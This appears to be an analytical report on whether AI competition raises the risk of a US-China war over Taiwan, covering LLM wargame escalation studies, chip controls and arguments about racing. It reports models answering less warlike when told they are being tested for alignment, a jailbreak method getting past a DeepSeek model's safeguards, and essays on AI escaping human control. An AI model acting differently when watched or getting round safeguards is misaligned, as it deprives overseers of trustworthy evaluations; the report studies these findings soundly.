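The crisis becomes a war between the two countries only if Chinese leaders approve the request and the United States responds in kind. Chinese leaders could instead wait, call Washington or demand an apology. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan island, and the Chinese pilot died. China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days before the two governments settled the matter. AI makes a similar settlement harder if several ambiguous events happen together and seem to confirm each other. If any one of steps 2 to 5 didn't happen, leaders would have more reason to wait.

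### Experiments with language models

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame in which 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president. The game was set in 2026, with an American carrier group facing Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon. They then learned that the president had used it, that it had misfired and that members of the militia were dead or injured, and recommended a response. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the same game.

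GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 options about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The models were more likely than the experts to choose "Hold fire unless fired upon", but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. GPT-3.5 was the most likely of the three to fire on Chinese vessels, and became more likely to do so when the instructions included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices.

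The experts' results are worrying for a different reason. Some teams were told that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, but this had no detectable effect on the outcome tested. This finding about people may stay relevant longer than the comparison with AI models, because all three models are now old.

Newer models still escalate in some games. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which all five models tested escalated, and a 2025 experiment with similar results for 12 more recent models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and announced an intention that they did not have to follow.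 The program randomly replaced some actions with more aggressive ones, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. No model made even a minimal concession. When one side took a nuclear action, including a threat, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

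GPT-5.2's behavior changed more than any other model's when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

Payne also reports that in the games about shifting power, the models' reasoning always referred to a closing window of opportunity. This is weak evidence for the theory of preventive war, because Claude was partly repeating its instructions. In one explanation, Claude wrote that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again".

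The results of the largest recent test are much less alarming. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios in many versions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers, but it also chose no escalation most often.

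The two results differ partly because Payne counted nuclear use over whole games, which averaged about 16 turns. A 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn would add up to about a 28 percent chance over 16 turns. That is still far below Payne's figures, so the design of the game probably matters too. His models had an opponent to beat, and their earlier moves affected later turns, while Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time.

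Models also give less warlike answers when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, and collected 12,800 answers. The average was about 21. When the prompt began with a sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values, the average fell to about 7, and every model's score fell. The chance of success had the most influence on the answers of 17 of the 20 models without that sentence, while civilian deaths had the most influence on 12 with it.

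### From games to real commands

None of these experiments shows what would happen in a real headquarters. The models chose from fixed lists and faced no consequences, while a commander can reject a model's advice or ask for another option. The experiments also used public models that had not been trained for a particular military command. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that few studies have systematically compared models' decisions with human decisions in realistic crises.

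The models' unreliability probably carries over to a real crisis better than their tendency to escalate. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed on 43 percent of crisis prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and added sentences about threats to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike led three models to choose them more often. A staff officer who asks only once may therefore mistake one of several possible answers for a firm recommendation.

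Chupilkin's result suggests that a model may seem more peaceful in an obvious safety test than it is in use. This is a problem for any defence ministry that approves a model based on such a test. A ministry could make its tests more reliable by repeating each question, varying the wording and hiding the purpose of the test.

The harm bad advice does depends on who receives it. The PLA sees decision-support software partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officers, according to Probasco and colleagues. Less capable officers may gain most from good advice, but they are less likely to notice when the advice is wrong, especially if they have only minutes to check it.

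### Could AI prevent a war?

In a volume produced with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues instead that AGI could reduce the risk of escalation, because crises escalate mainly when rivals misread each other. She defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. Such a system could work out how a blockade would affect each economy or how a rival would interpret a military exercise, and warn leaders about consequences they had missed. If both countries ran similar simulations and got similar forecasts, they would have a common starting point for negotiations.

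Some evidence suggests that military AI could reduce the risk of escalation. Models do not tire or panic, and the simulated teams in Lamparth's war game were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. Better surveillance could also reveal preparations for an invasion earlier, giving diplomats more time and making a surprise attack less attractive. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members under pressure reported that it was descending towards them. Software that pointed out the mistake in time might have saved the passengers.

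More accurate forecasts would not remove every cause of war. Each government would still gain from exaggerating its strength and hiding its plans, so the two countries' simulations would start from different information. Both simulations could show China's position getting worse, which would make a commitment problem clearer without solving it. Kreps accepts that leaders might trust a flawed system too much, and that errors could build up over a chain of decisions.

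Her argument also depends on each side being able to observe the other's progress, at least through test results and the scale of training. She acknowledges that a country that reveals its progress may fall behind one that hides it. Writing in 2025, she expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years and the danger of miscalculation to be greatest in the years before it arrives.

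## Beijing's motives and the odds of war

Xi Jinping and a few people around him would decide whether to attack Taiwan. Outsiders don't know what these leaders say to each other about it and have to rely on speeches, military exercises, industrial plans and occasional intelligence reports. Very little of this material connects Taiwan with AI.

### Beijing's stated reasons

The Communist Party treats Taiwan as unfinished business from the civil war and from an earlier humiliation, Japan's seizure of the island in 1895. The government set out its claim at length in 1993, 2000 and 2022, basing it mainly on history, law and national unity. In January 2019 Xi tied unification to China's "national rejuvenation", which the party wants to complete by 2049, and said the dispute should not pass from one generation to the next. He also refused to rule out force. He said much the same at the party congress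 of October 2022, which opened nine days after the United States announced its first broad chip controls.

American analysts add motives that Beijing does not publicize. Collins and Erickson (2024), in *Annexation of Taiwan*, stress that Taiwan, as a prosperous democracy with a largely Chinese heritage, is an awkward example for the party, and that controlling the island would let China dominate the approaches to Japan, South Korea and the Philippines. They think Beijing would also want to capture Taiwan's industry as intact as possible, but the motives they call "core" are political.

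Beijing's claim to Taiwan dates from 1949, so AI did not cause it, but AI could affect when Beijing acts on the claim and how much it will risk. The argument that it already does comes mostly from Washington. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China's threats toward Taiwan*, written after a House hearing in September 2025, argues that Beijing's pressure on the island looks more menacing if Beijing expects AGI within four years, and that China's leaders might even accept a global depression in return for a lasting advantage in AI. A Chinese leader could reason this way, but the article offers no evidence that any leader has.

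### Chinese exercises and American chip controls

If chip controls were pushing Beijing towards force, the timing of its military exercises might show it. China's armed forces announced seven major exercises around Taiwan between August 2022 and the end of 2025. The table lists each exercise with the event that Beijing cited or that immediately preceded it, and with the most recent tightening of American controls at the time.

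| Exercise | Political event | Time since controls last tightened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Visit to Taipei by Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House | No broad controls yet |
| April 2023 | Meeting in California between President Tsai and Pelosi's successor | 6 months |
| August 2023 | Stopovers in the United States by Vice-President Lai | 10 months |
| May 2024 | Lai's inauguration as president | 7 months |
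| October 2024 | Lai's National Day speech | 12 months |
| April 2025 | Lai's description of China as a "foreign hostile force" | 2½ months |
| December 2025 | $11 billion American arms package | 3 months |

The controls date from October 2022, October 2023, December 2024, and January, April and September 2025. The first set came a month before ChatGPT's release, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out, so Beijing has had the whole of the current AI boom to respond.

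Every exercise began within three weeks of the political event listed beside it, and none began within two months of new chip controls. The last one came three weeks after Trump said he would loosen controls by allowing sales of the H200.

Beijing responded to the controls with trade measures and legal complaints. It challenged the October 2022 rules at the World Trade Organization. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, one day after Washington issued new controls. In October 2025 it announced broad restrictions on rare earths, ten days after another American rule.

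China's motive is harder to determine in two cases. In December 2024, Taiwan reported about 90 Chinese navy and coast guard ships in nearby waters, a week after new chip controls and a few days after Lai returned from a Pacific tour that included stops on American soil. China never announced an exercise, so there is no stated reason to compare with the alternatives. The second case is the surge in Chinese military activity in October and November 2026, which began before the November chip rule took effect. Yang (2026) concludes in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t* that it was probably several overlapping operations, not a single coordinated exercise.

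The comparison is good evidence that chip controls do not usually trigger exercises, but only weak evidence against a smaller effect. The three-week periods after the six sets of controls cover about a tenth of the days in question, so seven exercises held on random dates would have had close to an even chance of all falling outside those periods.

The events Beijing cites as triggers for its exercises can also be pretexts. Large exercises take months to plan, and Taiwan's politics regularly provide events to cite. Beijing did not hold a major exercise in response to Lai's National Day speech of October 2025, which came shortly before a meeting between Xi and Trump. This suggests that Beijing chooses which provocations to answer.

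Military exercises are also poor evidence of whether Beijing fears losing the AI race, because they are mostly signals to Taipei and Washington, and that fear would be a strange thing to signal. If the fear existed, it would more likely affect a secret judgement about how long China can wait, which could change without any increase in naval activity.

### What Chinese leaders seem to believe about AGI

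AI would give Beijing a reason to hurry only if Beijing thought AI could decide the balance of power. Most of what its officials publish suggests otherwise. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this description. It sets targets for adoption, calling for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

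According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential Chinese view treats AI much like electricity. A rival school expects AGI to come from "embodied AI", such as robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world, and doubts that ever-larger language models will achieve it. Embodied AI appears in China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan. People who hold either view have little reason to think a huge American data centre would decide the contest. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies as "playing a different game" from American ones, even as they rush to build strong models.

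Whether and how far China is pursuing AGI is less settled than these accounts imply. In a study for CNAS, Stokes considers four ways of interpreting China's AI effort. He finds that none is enough on its own and that the Chinese approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that several AI experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously.

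That description no longer fits the companies well. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs (2026), who gives both examples in *Trump on superintelligence*, suspects that Chinese firms now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. The beliefs of company scientists may take years to reach the Politburo, if they reach it at all.

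In public, Chinese officials have mostly worried about AI's threat to order at home. In September 2026, after a week of American warnings about human extinction, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. His first concern was social stability, which he saw as threatened by deepfakes and influence operations, and his second was cyberattacks. He did not mention extinction, according to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026). But the same week, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks of losing control of AI.

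### The Qiushi essay

Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much starker warning. *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), signed Qing Yuan, states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on 27 November in a shorter article.

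Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But as jacquesthibs notes, the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers take the key term in the looser sense of a "burst" of intelligence. The passage also takes up only a few lines of a long article that is otherwise about slow negotiations, poor countries' lack of computing power and the need for a larger UN role.

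The essay does not mention Taiwan. It criticises repeated unilateral export controls, which it blames for splitting the AI supply chain and for reducing trust between the major powers until they can hardly cooperate on military AI. It also warns that automated command systems shorten the time for decisions and that a software error could quickly escalate a conflict. It proposes building trust gradually, starting with uncontroversial projects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and does not ask anyone to slow AI down.

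### Why a change of belief would matter

Qing Yuan fears that people will lose control of AI. A fear that the United States will keep control of AI and use it against China would have quite different consequences for Taiwan.

A leader who thinks of AI as something like electricity can tolerate an American lead of several months, because how well each country uses the technology over decades matters more. That view gives no reason to attack Taiwan in 2028 rather than 2038.

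A Chinese leader who expected an American company to reach a decisive AGI soon would face the situation that theories of preventive war describe. Stopping Taiwan's chip plants would then have a value it lacks today. War would still be a late resort, since Beijing could first steal models, fund a crash programme and buy every foreign chip it was allowed to buy. In 2026, however, it held most of the approved H200 chips at the border. A government that thought the next two years would settle the AI race would probably have let them in. This is some of the better evidence about Chinese beliefs, because holding the chips back meant giving up computing power, though it also fits a government that expects a long race and wants its own chip industry.

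Fear of losing control of AI gives Beijing a reason to want an agreement, since a runaway American system would endanger China too. But halting Taiwan's chip plants would slow AI development everywhere, so someone frightened enough of superintelligence could, in principle, see that as a reason to attack. No published Chinese source makes that argument, and a war would be an extraordinarily destructive way to delay AI.

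Beijing's beliefs about AGI can change faster than its fleets or factories. An order to clear the H200s through customs, a state programme to build AGI by a fixed date, or remarks by Xi himself that treat AGI as decisive would be better signs of a change than another worried essay.

### Where the 2027 date comes from

Much of the discussion about the odds of war focuses on 2027, the hundredth anniversary of the PLA's founding. In October 2020 the party set a goal of modernising the armed forces by then. The following March Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the region, told the Senate that China might threaten Taiwan "in the next six years", and people began to treat the two dates as one in public debate.

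In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said the United States knew from intelligence that Xi had instructed the PLA to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan successfully. Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year. According to American officials, Xi told Biden that November that he had heard the talk of plans for 2027 or 2035 and that no such plans existed, but he would have said this even if they did.

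The date is therefore a deadline for capability, and the PLA could meet it without Xi deciding to use that capability. Davidson's successor, Admiral John Aquilino, testified in 2024 that all signs pointed to the PLA meeting the deadline. Collins and Erickson, who quote him, think Beijing will probably try to annex Taiwan before 2030 unless the United States invests heavily in deterrence.

American intelligence agencies judged in their annual threat assessment of March 2026 that Chinese leaders did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had reported that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The two statements are compatible, since China can expect to be able to win a war by then without planning to start one.

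Purges make it harder to judge whether China could invade Taiwan. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, head of the joint staff. Losing its top commanders probably makes the army less ready for an invasion, but it may also leave fewer people willing to tell Xi that the army isn't ready.

### Surveys and forecasts

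Published odds vary widely, partly because people are answering different questions. In late 2024 the Atlantic Council asked 357 strategists whether they agreed that China would try to retake Taiwan by force within ten years, and 65 percent did. That figure is the share who agreed, not the probability they assigned, since someone who thought the chance was 55 percent and someone who was certain would both agree.

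Forecasts on the prediction market Manifold put the probability of an invasion at 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. These figures imply a chance of about 10 percent in each of 2028 and 2029, if no invasion has happened before that year. But Manifold's users bet with play money, and a market on a distant event gives them little reason to correct a price that is somewhat too high.

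History suggests a far lower number. China has not invaded Taiwan in the 77 years since 1949. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, gives odds of 1 in 79, or about 1.3 percent a year. The rule ignores everything that has changed since 1949, and China lacked the ships to invade for most of that time. Most serious estimates put the annual chance of an invasion between 1 and 10 percent, a range too wide to support precise claims.

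A blockade or quarantine should be forecast separately from an invasion. In a CSIS survey from late 2023, about nine in ten American specialists thought China could carry out a quarantine led by its coast guard, while only about a quarter thought it could mount an effective invasion. Taiwanese specialists were more sceptical about both. These are opinions about what China can do, and an easier operation is not necessarily more likely. A blockade would give other governments months to organise a response, whereas a successful invasion might be over before they agreed on one. Still, several of the exercises in the table rehearsed closing Taiwan's ports, and coercion can begin with a few ship inspections that Beijing could call off. The chance of some such action is very likely higher than the chance of an invasion, but a prediction market on invasion alone does not cover it.

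### Is the countdown a mirage?

Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, an opinion article for Fortune, argues that observers have convinced themselves of a timetable for war that Beijing is not following. Liu grew up in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, when people there expected war. The province is now expanding an airport three kilometres from Kinmen, an island that Taiwan controls, and adding high-speed rail lines and industrial parks along the coast. China also subsidises companies in Fujian to hire young people from Taiwan. Liu thinks a government that expected war soon would fortify the coast instead, and sees Taiwan's low place on the agenda of the September summit as another sign that both governments want stability.

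The hiring subsidies are the most telling evidence, since they make sense only if Beijing expects persuasion to have time to work. The construction is weaker evidence, because armies can use runways and railways, and provincial officials with growth targets would keep building even if a few people in Beijing had a date for war in mind. Liu accepts that the boom does not rule out a conflict and that Beijing is keeping the option of force.

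In Liu's account, Beijing's patience depends on its confidence that time favours China and that Taipei will not declare independence. The account does not discuss AI, but an American breakthrough could matter if it led Chinese leaders to believe that time was no longer on their side.

### How much could AI add?

No published estimate isolates AI's share of the risk. Forecasters give a single probability of invasion, and analysts who think AI matters describe the direction of its effect but not the size. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, for example, warns that treating AI as a zero-sum race could raise the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan, but does not estimate the increase.

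Expert views on how AI competition affects the risk of war over Taiwan range from almost no effect to a potentially large one. The Council on Foreign Relations is near the low end, as are Powers-Riggs and Bresnick unless Beijing comes to feel irrevocably behind. The Defense One article is near the high end because it describes a scenario in which leaders would accept an economic depression to win.

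Much of this disagreement is about two quantities: the chance, b, that Chinese leaders come to see AGI as both near and decisive, and the factor, m, by which that belief would multiply the yearly chance of an invasion. If the yearly chance without AI is h, AI adds h × b × (m − 1) to it. The figures below are illustrative and use an h of 2 percent.

| Illustrative view | b | m | Yearly chance of invasion |
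|---|---|---|---|
| AI hardly matters | 0.05 | 1.5 | 2.05% |
| A change of belief is possible and dangerous | 0.2 | 3 | 2.8% |
| A change of belief is likely and very dangerous | 0.5 | 5 | 6% |
| The same belief makes Beijing more cautious | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.8% |

The public evidence from 2026 suggests that b is low for now. Official plans are about adoption, the chips sat in Hong Kong, and the most alarmed official text calls for cooperation. AI's present contribution is therefore closer to the first row than to the third, although one dramatic American advance could raise b within months.

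The last row is included because m may be 1 or less. A Chinese government that took AGI seriously might also conclude that the United States would now fight for the chip plants, or that a war would wreck the economy that pays for China's own AI programme.

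## Does the risk of war justify faster AI development?

The public evidence suggests that AI adds little to the present risk of war over Taiwan. Even so, American officials often cite competition with China as a reason not to slow AI development. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). That argument is about who leads in AI, not whether faster development would make war more or less likely.

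### Three separate claims

The case for speed usually combines three claims:

1. A Chinese lead in AI would be very harmful.
2. The United States must develop AI faster to prevent one.
3. Faster American development makes war less likely.

The first claim could be true and the second false, because the United States might stay ahead at a slower pace. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules safety campaigners actually propose would change the race by "maybe 1-2%", compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. Even if the first two claims are true, the third could be false if racing kept China behind but convinced Beijing that it had to act soon. Speed could also reduce the risk of war without affecting who led.

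The first claim also depends on what a lead would allow a country to do. *counter considerations on ai arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, begins with the premise that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, which advocates of racing rarely spell out. Bauschard (2026) similarly argues in *The Race to What?* that China would gain a serious advantage if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect or counter, but not if it merely ranked one place higher on a leaderboard.

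A government can widen a lead by moving faster or by holding its rival back. Chip controls hold the rival back without requiring any American company to train a stronger model sooner. In early 2026 the Trump administration wanted American companies to race ahead while it approved sales of H200 chips to China. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now wants slower American development and fewer chips for China.

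### The case for speed

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known official call for a race. It recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as people in all cognitive domains.

The Manhattan Project is a less encouraging precedent for faster AI development than it seems. Many scientists joined it because they feared a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from building one, but the project continued.

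President Trump argued against a slowdown in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had supported one, saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He added that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He also called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to the Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026).

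David Sacks, who has shaped much of the administration's AI policy, suspects that leading companies want rules that would handicap newer rivals. If their unreleased models frighten them, he says, they can slow down without anyone's permission. This is a fair challenge to their motives, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

The administration does sometimes intervene. In June 2026 it banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord calls for outside evaluators and board oversight.

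Officials disagree about whether to work with Beijing on AI safety. Trump rejected calls to do so, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October. A day later, International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reported that Bessent thought more cooperation with China was desirable but criticised "alarmism" about AI.

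None of these statements explains how faster AI development would prevent a war. The usual answer is that an American lead in AI would deter China from attacking Taiwan. But if China expects the United States to gain that lead, it could decide to attack before American forces can use it.

### Would a shorter transition be safer?

Sarah Kreps's "Racing toward clarity", a chapter in the 2025 volume on AGI and international security, argues more directly that faster development could improve stability and prevent war. She expects the danger of miscalculation to peak before AGI arrives, so getting through those years quickly would leave less time for a fatal mistake.

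Faster AI development can reduce the total risk of war by shortening the uncertain period, but only if it doesn't raise the yearly risk too much. Suppose the period would last 15 years and add 1 percentage point to each year's chance of war, or about 14 percent in total. Shortening it to five years would cut the total to about 5 percent if the yearly risk stayed the same. If the yearly risk tripled, the total would still be about 14 percent.

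Shortening the transition would probably raise the yearly risk of war. In Powell's account of preventive war, a sudden shift in power is more dangerous than a gradual one, and a shorter transition would fit the same shift into fewer years. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest if wars start mainly from misunderstanding, and weakest if they start because one side correctly expects to be weaker later.

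The case for faster development also depends on how much longer the uncertainty would otherwise last. Kreps had in mind a wait of 15 to 30 years. If full AGI is only a few years away, speeding up can save little time.

### Hurrying before a war cuts off chips

Another argument for speed is that a war over Taiwan could start for reasons unrelated to AI. Such a war would stop most of the growth in American compute, so the United States might want to advance its AI as far as possible while it can still buy chips.

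The strength of this argument depends on the yearly chance of war. If that chance is 2 percent, finishing a project a year earlier lowers the chance that war interrupts it by at most 2 percentage points. If it is 10 percent, which is near the top of serious estimates, the reduction is at most 10 points.

The risk of war is a better reason to buy chips early than to build stronger models early. American companies could keep filling data centres and building plants in Arizona while improving their models more slowly. If war came, they would have a large stock of chips and would have done more safety research. They would also probably stay ahead of China in compute for several years.

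Visibly rushing AI development to finish before a war could also make Beijing more willing to start one, which would increase the risk used to justify the rush.

### Keeping a lead by denying chips

Anthropic's *2028* paper, published in May 2026, argues for a larger American lead, mainly through control of compute. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China is more effective at deploying them in its economy and armed forces and at spreading them abroad through cheap data centres.

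The paper argues that a large lead would also make AI safer. When competitors are close, companies feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them. It adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. One DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

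Most of the proposed measures would slow China's AI development. They include stopping chip smuggling, closing Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres, restricting chipmaking tools and punishing distillation. The American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres implements part of this. The paper also recommends that democracies adopt AI faster and export more of it, but none of its measures requires American companies to reach the next level of capability sooner.

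The paper says little about war. It argues that an overwhelming American advantage would be "a powerful deterrent to aggression", but its favourable scenario begins after the United States already has that advantage. The danger would probably be greater before then, while Beijing watched the American lead grow from a few months towards two years.

In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions seven of the paper's assumptions. Ding, who has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away, points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic now expects it in 2028.

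Ding's main objection is that general-purpose technologies spread slowly. Anthropic says a government could put new military capabilities into the field in weeks. In his research on electricity, Ding found that it changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He also cites an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around the AI agents. Reorganising a whole army this way would take far longer.

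He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster if the two countries' models were equally good. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite having strong domestic suppliers. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, chip controls look less attractive, because China would have time to build its own chip supply.

A reader replied that Ding barely considers whether AI will speed up its own development. That is a weakness in late 2026, when several companies report that AI has begun to do so. But even if Ding is wrong about how fast models will improve, armed forces may still change as slowly as Ding expects.

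If Ding is right, a lead of a year or two in AI brings little military power, and Beijing has little reason to attack over it. Anthropic argues that the lead is worth much more, but if so, pursuing it is also more dangerous, because Beijing has a stronger reason to prevent it.

Ding is also unconvinced that a large American lead would be safer. He cites a theoretical study in which Armstrong and colleagues found that additional competitors make a race more dangerous when capability is low but can make it less dangerous when capability is high. He adds that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, and that Anthropic should acknowledge this disadvantage even if the controls are worth it.

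### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would bring a "triple risk" of being overtaken, going to war and losing control of AI. The risk of being overtaken is easy to overlook. At most one side can win, and if the United States starts a race, it could provoke China to try harder than it otherwise would.

Rendall and colleagues also argue that a race would speed up military AI, and that a weaker state might let AI take part in nuclear launch decisions because it feared losing its weapons in a first strike. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, known as "dead hand", during the Cold War. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of launch decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep that promise while falling behind.

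Losing control of AI is the risk with no precedent in earlier arms races. Developers can build a powerful system faster if they don't make sure that it pursues the goals they intended. A race leaves less time for this work and makes it harder for rivals to share what they learn. It also encourages secrecy, which gives outsiders less chance to notice problems. The least cautious developer may then determine what happens to everyone. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, makes a related argument in "Unbridled AI competition invites disaster", his chapter in the same volume as Kreps's.

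Some advocates of racing argue that the danger of losing control of AI is a reason to move faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that if the United States had a "healthy lead," it could "cash in" part of it to spend more time on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power inside the United States.

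As their reply shows, a lead would not guarantee safety, but it could still be useful. A government that wanted to slow down would have more room to do so if its nearest rival were two years behind instead of six months.

Rendall and colleagues also question whether a race to superintelligence is happening. China is not obviously trying to build it first, at least in public, and the United States has repeatedly loosened controls on the chips China would need. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

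Technology companies did much of the promotion of this idea. Transformer has reported on how Silicon Valley persuaded Washington to accept it, and Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying comes from the industry. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The Cairo Review found the same zero-sum view among American policymakers and think tanks, who often assume that whoever reaches AGI first wins.

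Companies that gain from the story of a race with China have a motive to exaggerate it, but that doesn't make it false. Chinese companies compete hard, and some now talk openly about AI that improves itself. Motives are also a poor guide because critics can find a selfish one on either side. Some accuse companies of promoting the race for profit, while Sacks accuses companies of calling for a slowdown to protect their position.

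### When racing is a prisoner's dilemma

Governments may feel trapped in a race they dislike. A 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon treats the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

A simple example, not taken from RAND, shows when this happens. Suppose a decisive lead is worth B. If both countries race or both hold back, each has an even chance of getting the lead. If only one races, that country is certain to get it. Each country that races also adds a chance of losing control of AI, with an expected harm of h to each side.

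| | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | B/2 | −h |
| **Race** | B − h | B/2 − 2h |

In both columns, racing is better than holding back only if h is less than B/2. If h is above zero, each side does better when both hold back than when both race. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when racing adds some danger, but less than half the value of the prize.

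If B is 10 and h is 2, each country gets 5 when both hold back and 1 when both race, but each is tempted to race because racing alone yields 8. If h is 6, racing alone yields only 4, and a country does better to hold back whether or not its rival does.

Whether governments are in this trap therefore depends on what they believe. A leader who thinks the danger is "a hoax" sets h near zero and wants to race. One who agrees with Ding that AI spreads slowly sees a small B and may see no reason to race. If governments do face a prisoner's dilemma, telling them that mutual restraint is better will not be enough, because each already knows that. They would need a way to check that the other side was holding back, and a penalty for cheating.

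The example leaves out war and treats the two sides as equal. A country that is already far ahead gains less from racing, since it would probably keep its lead anyway. This weakens the United States' case for speed more than China's.

### Amodei's call for pacing

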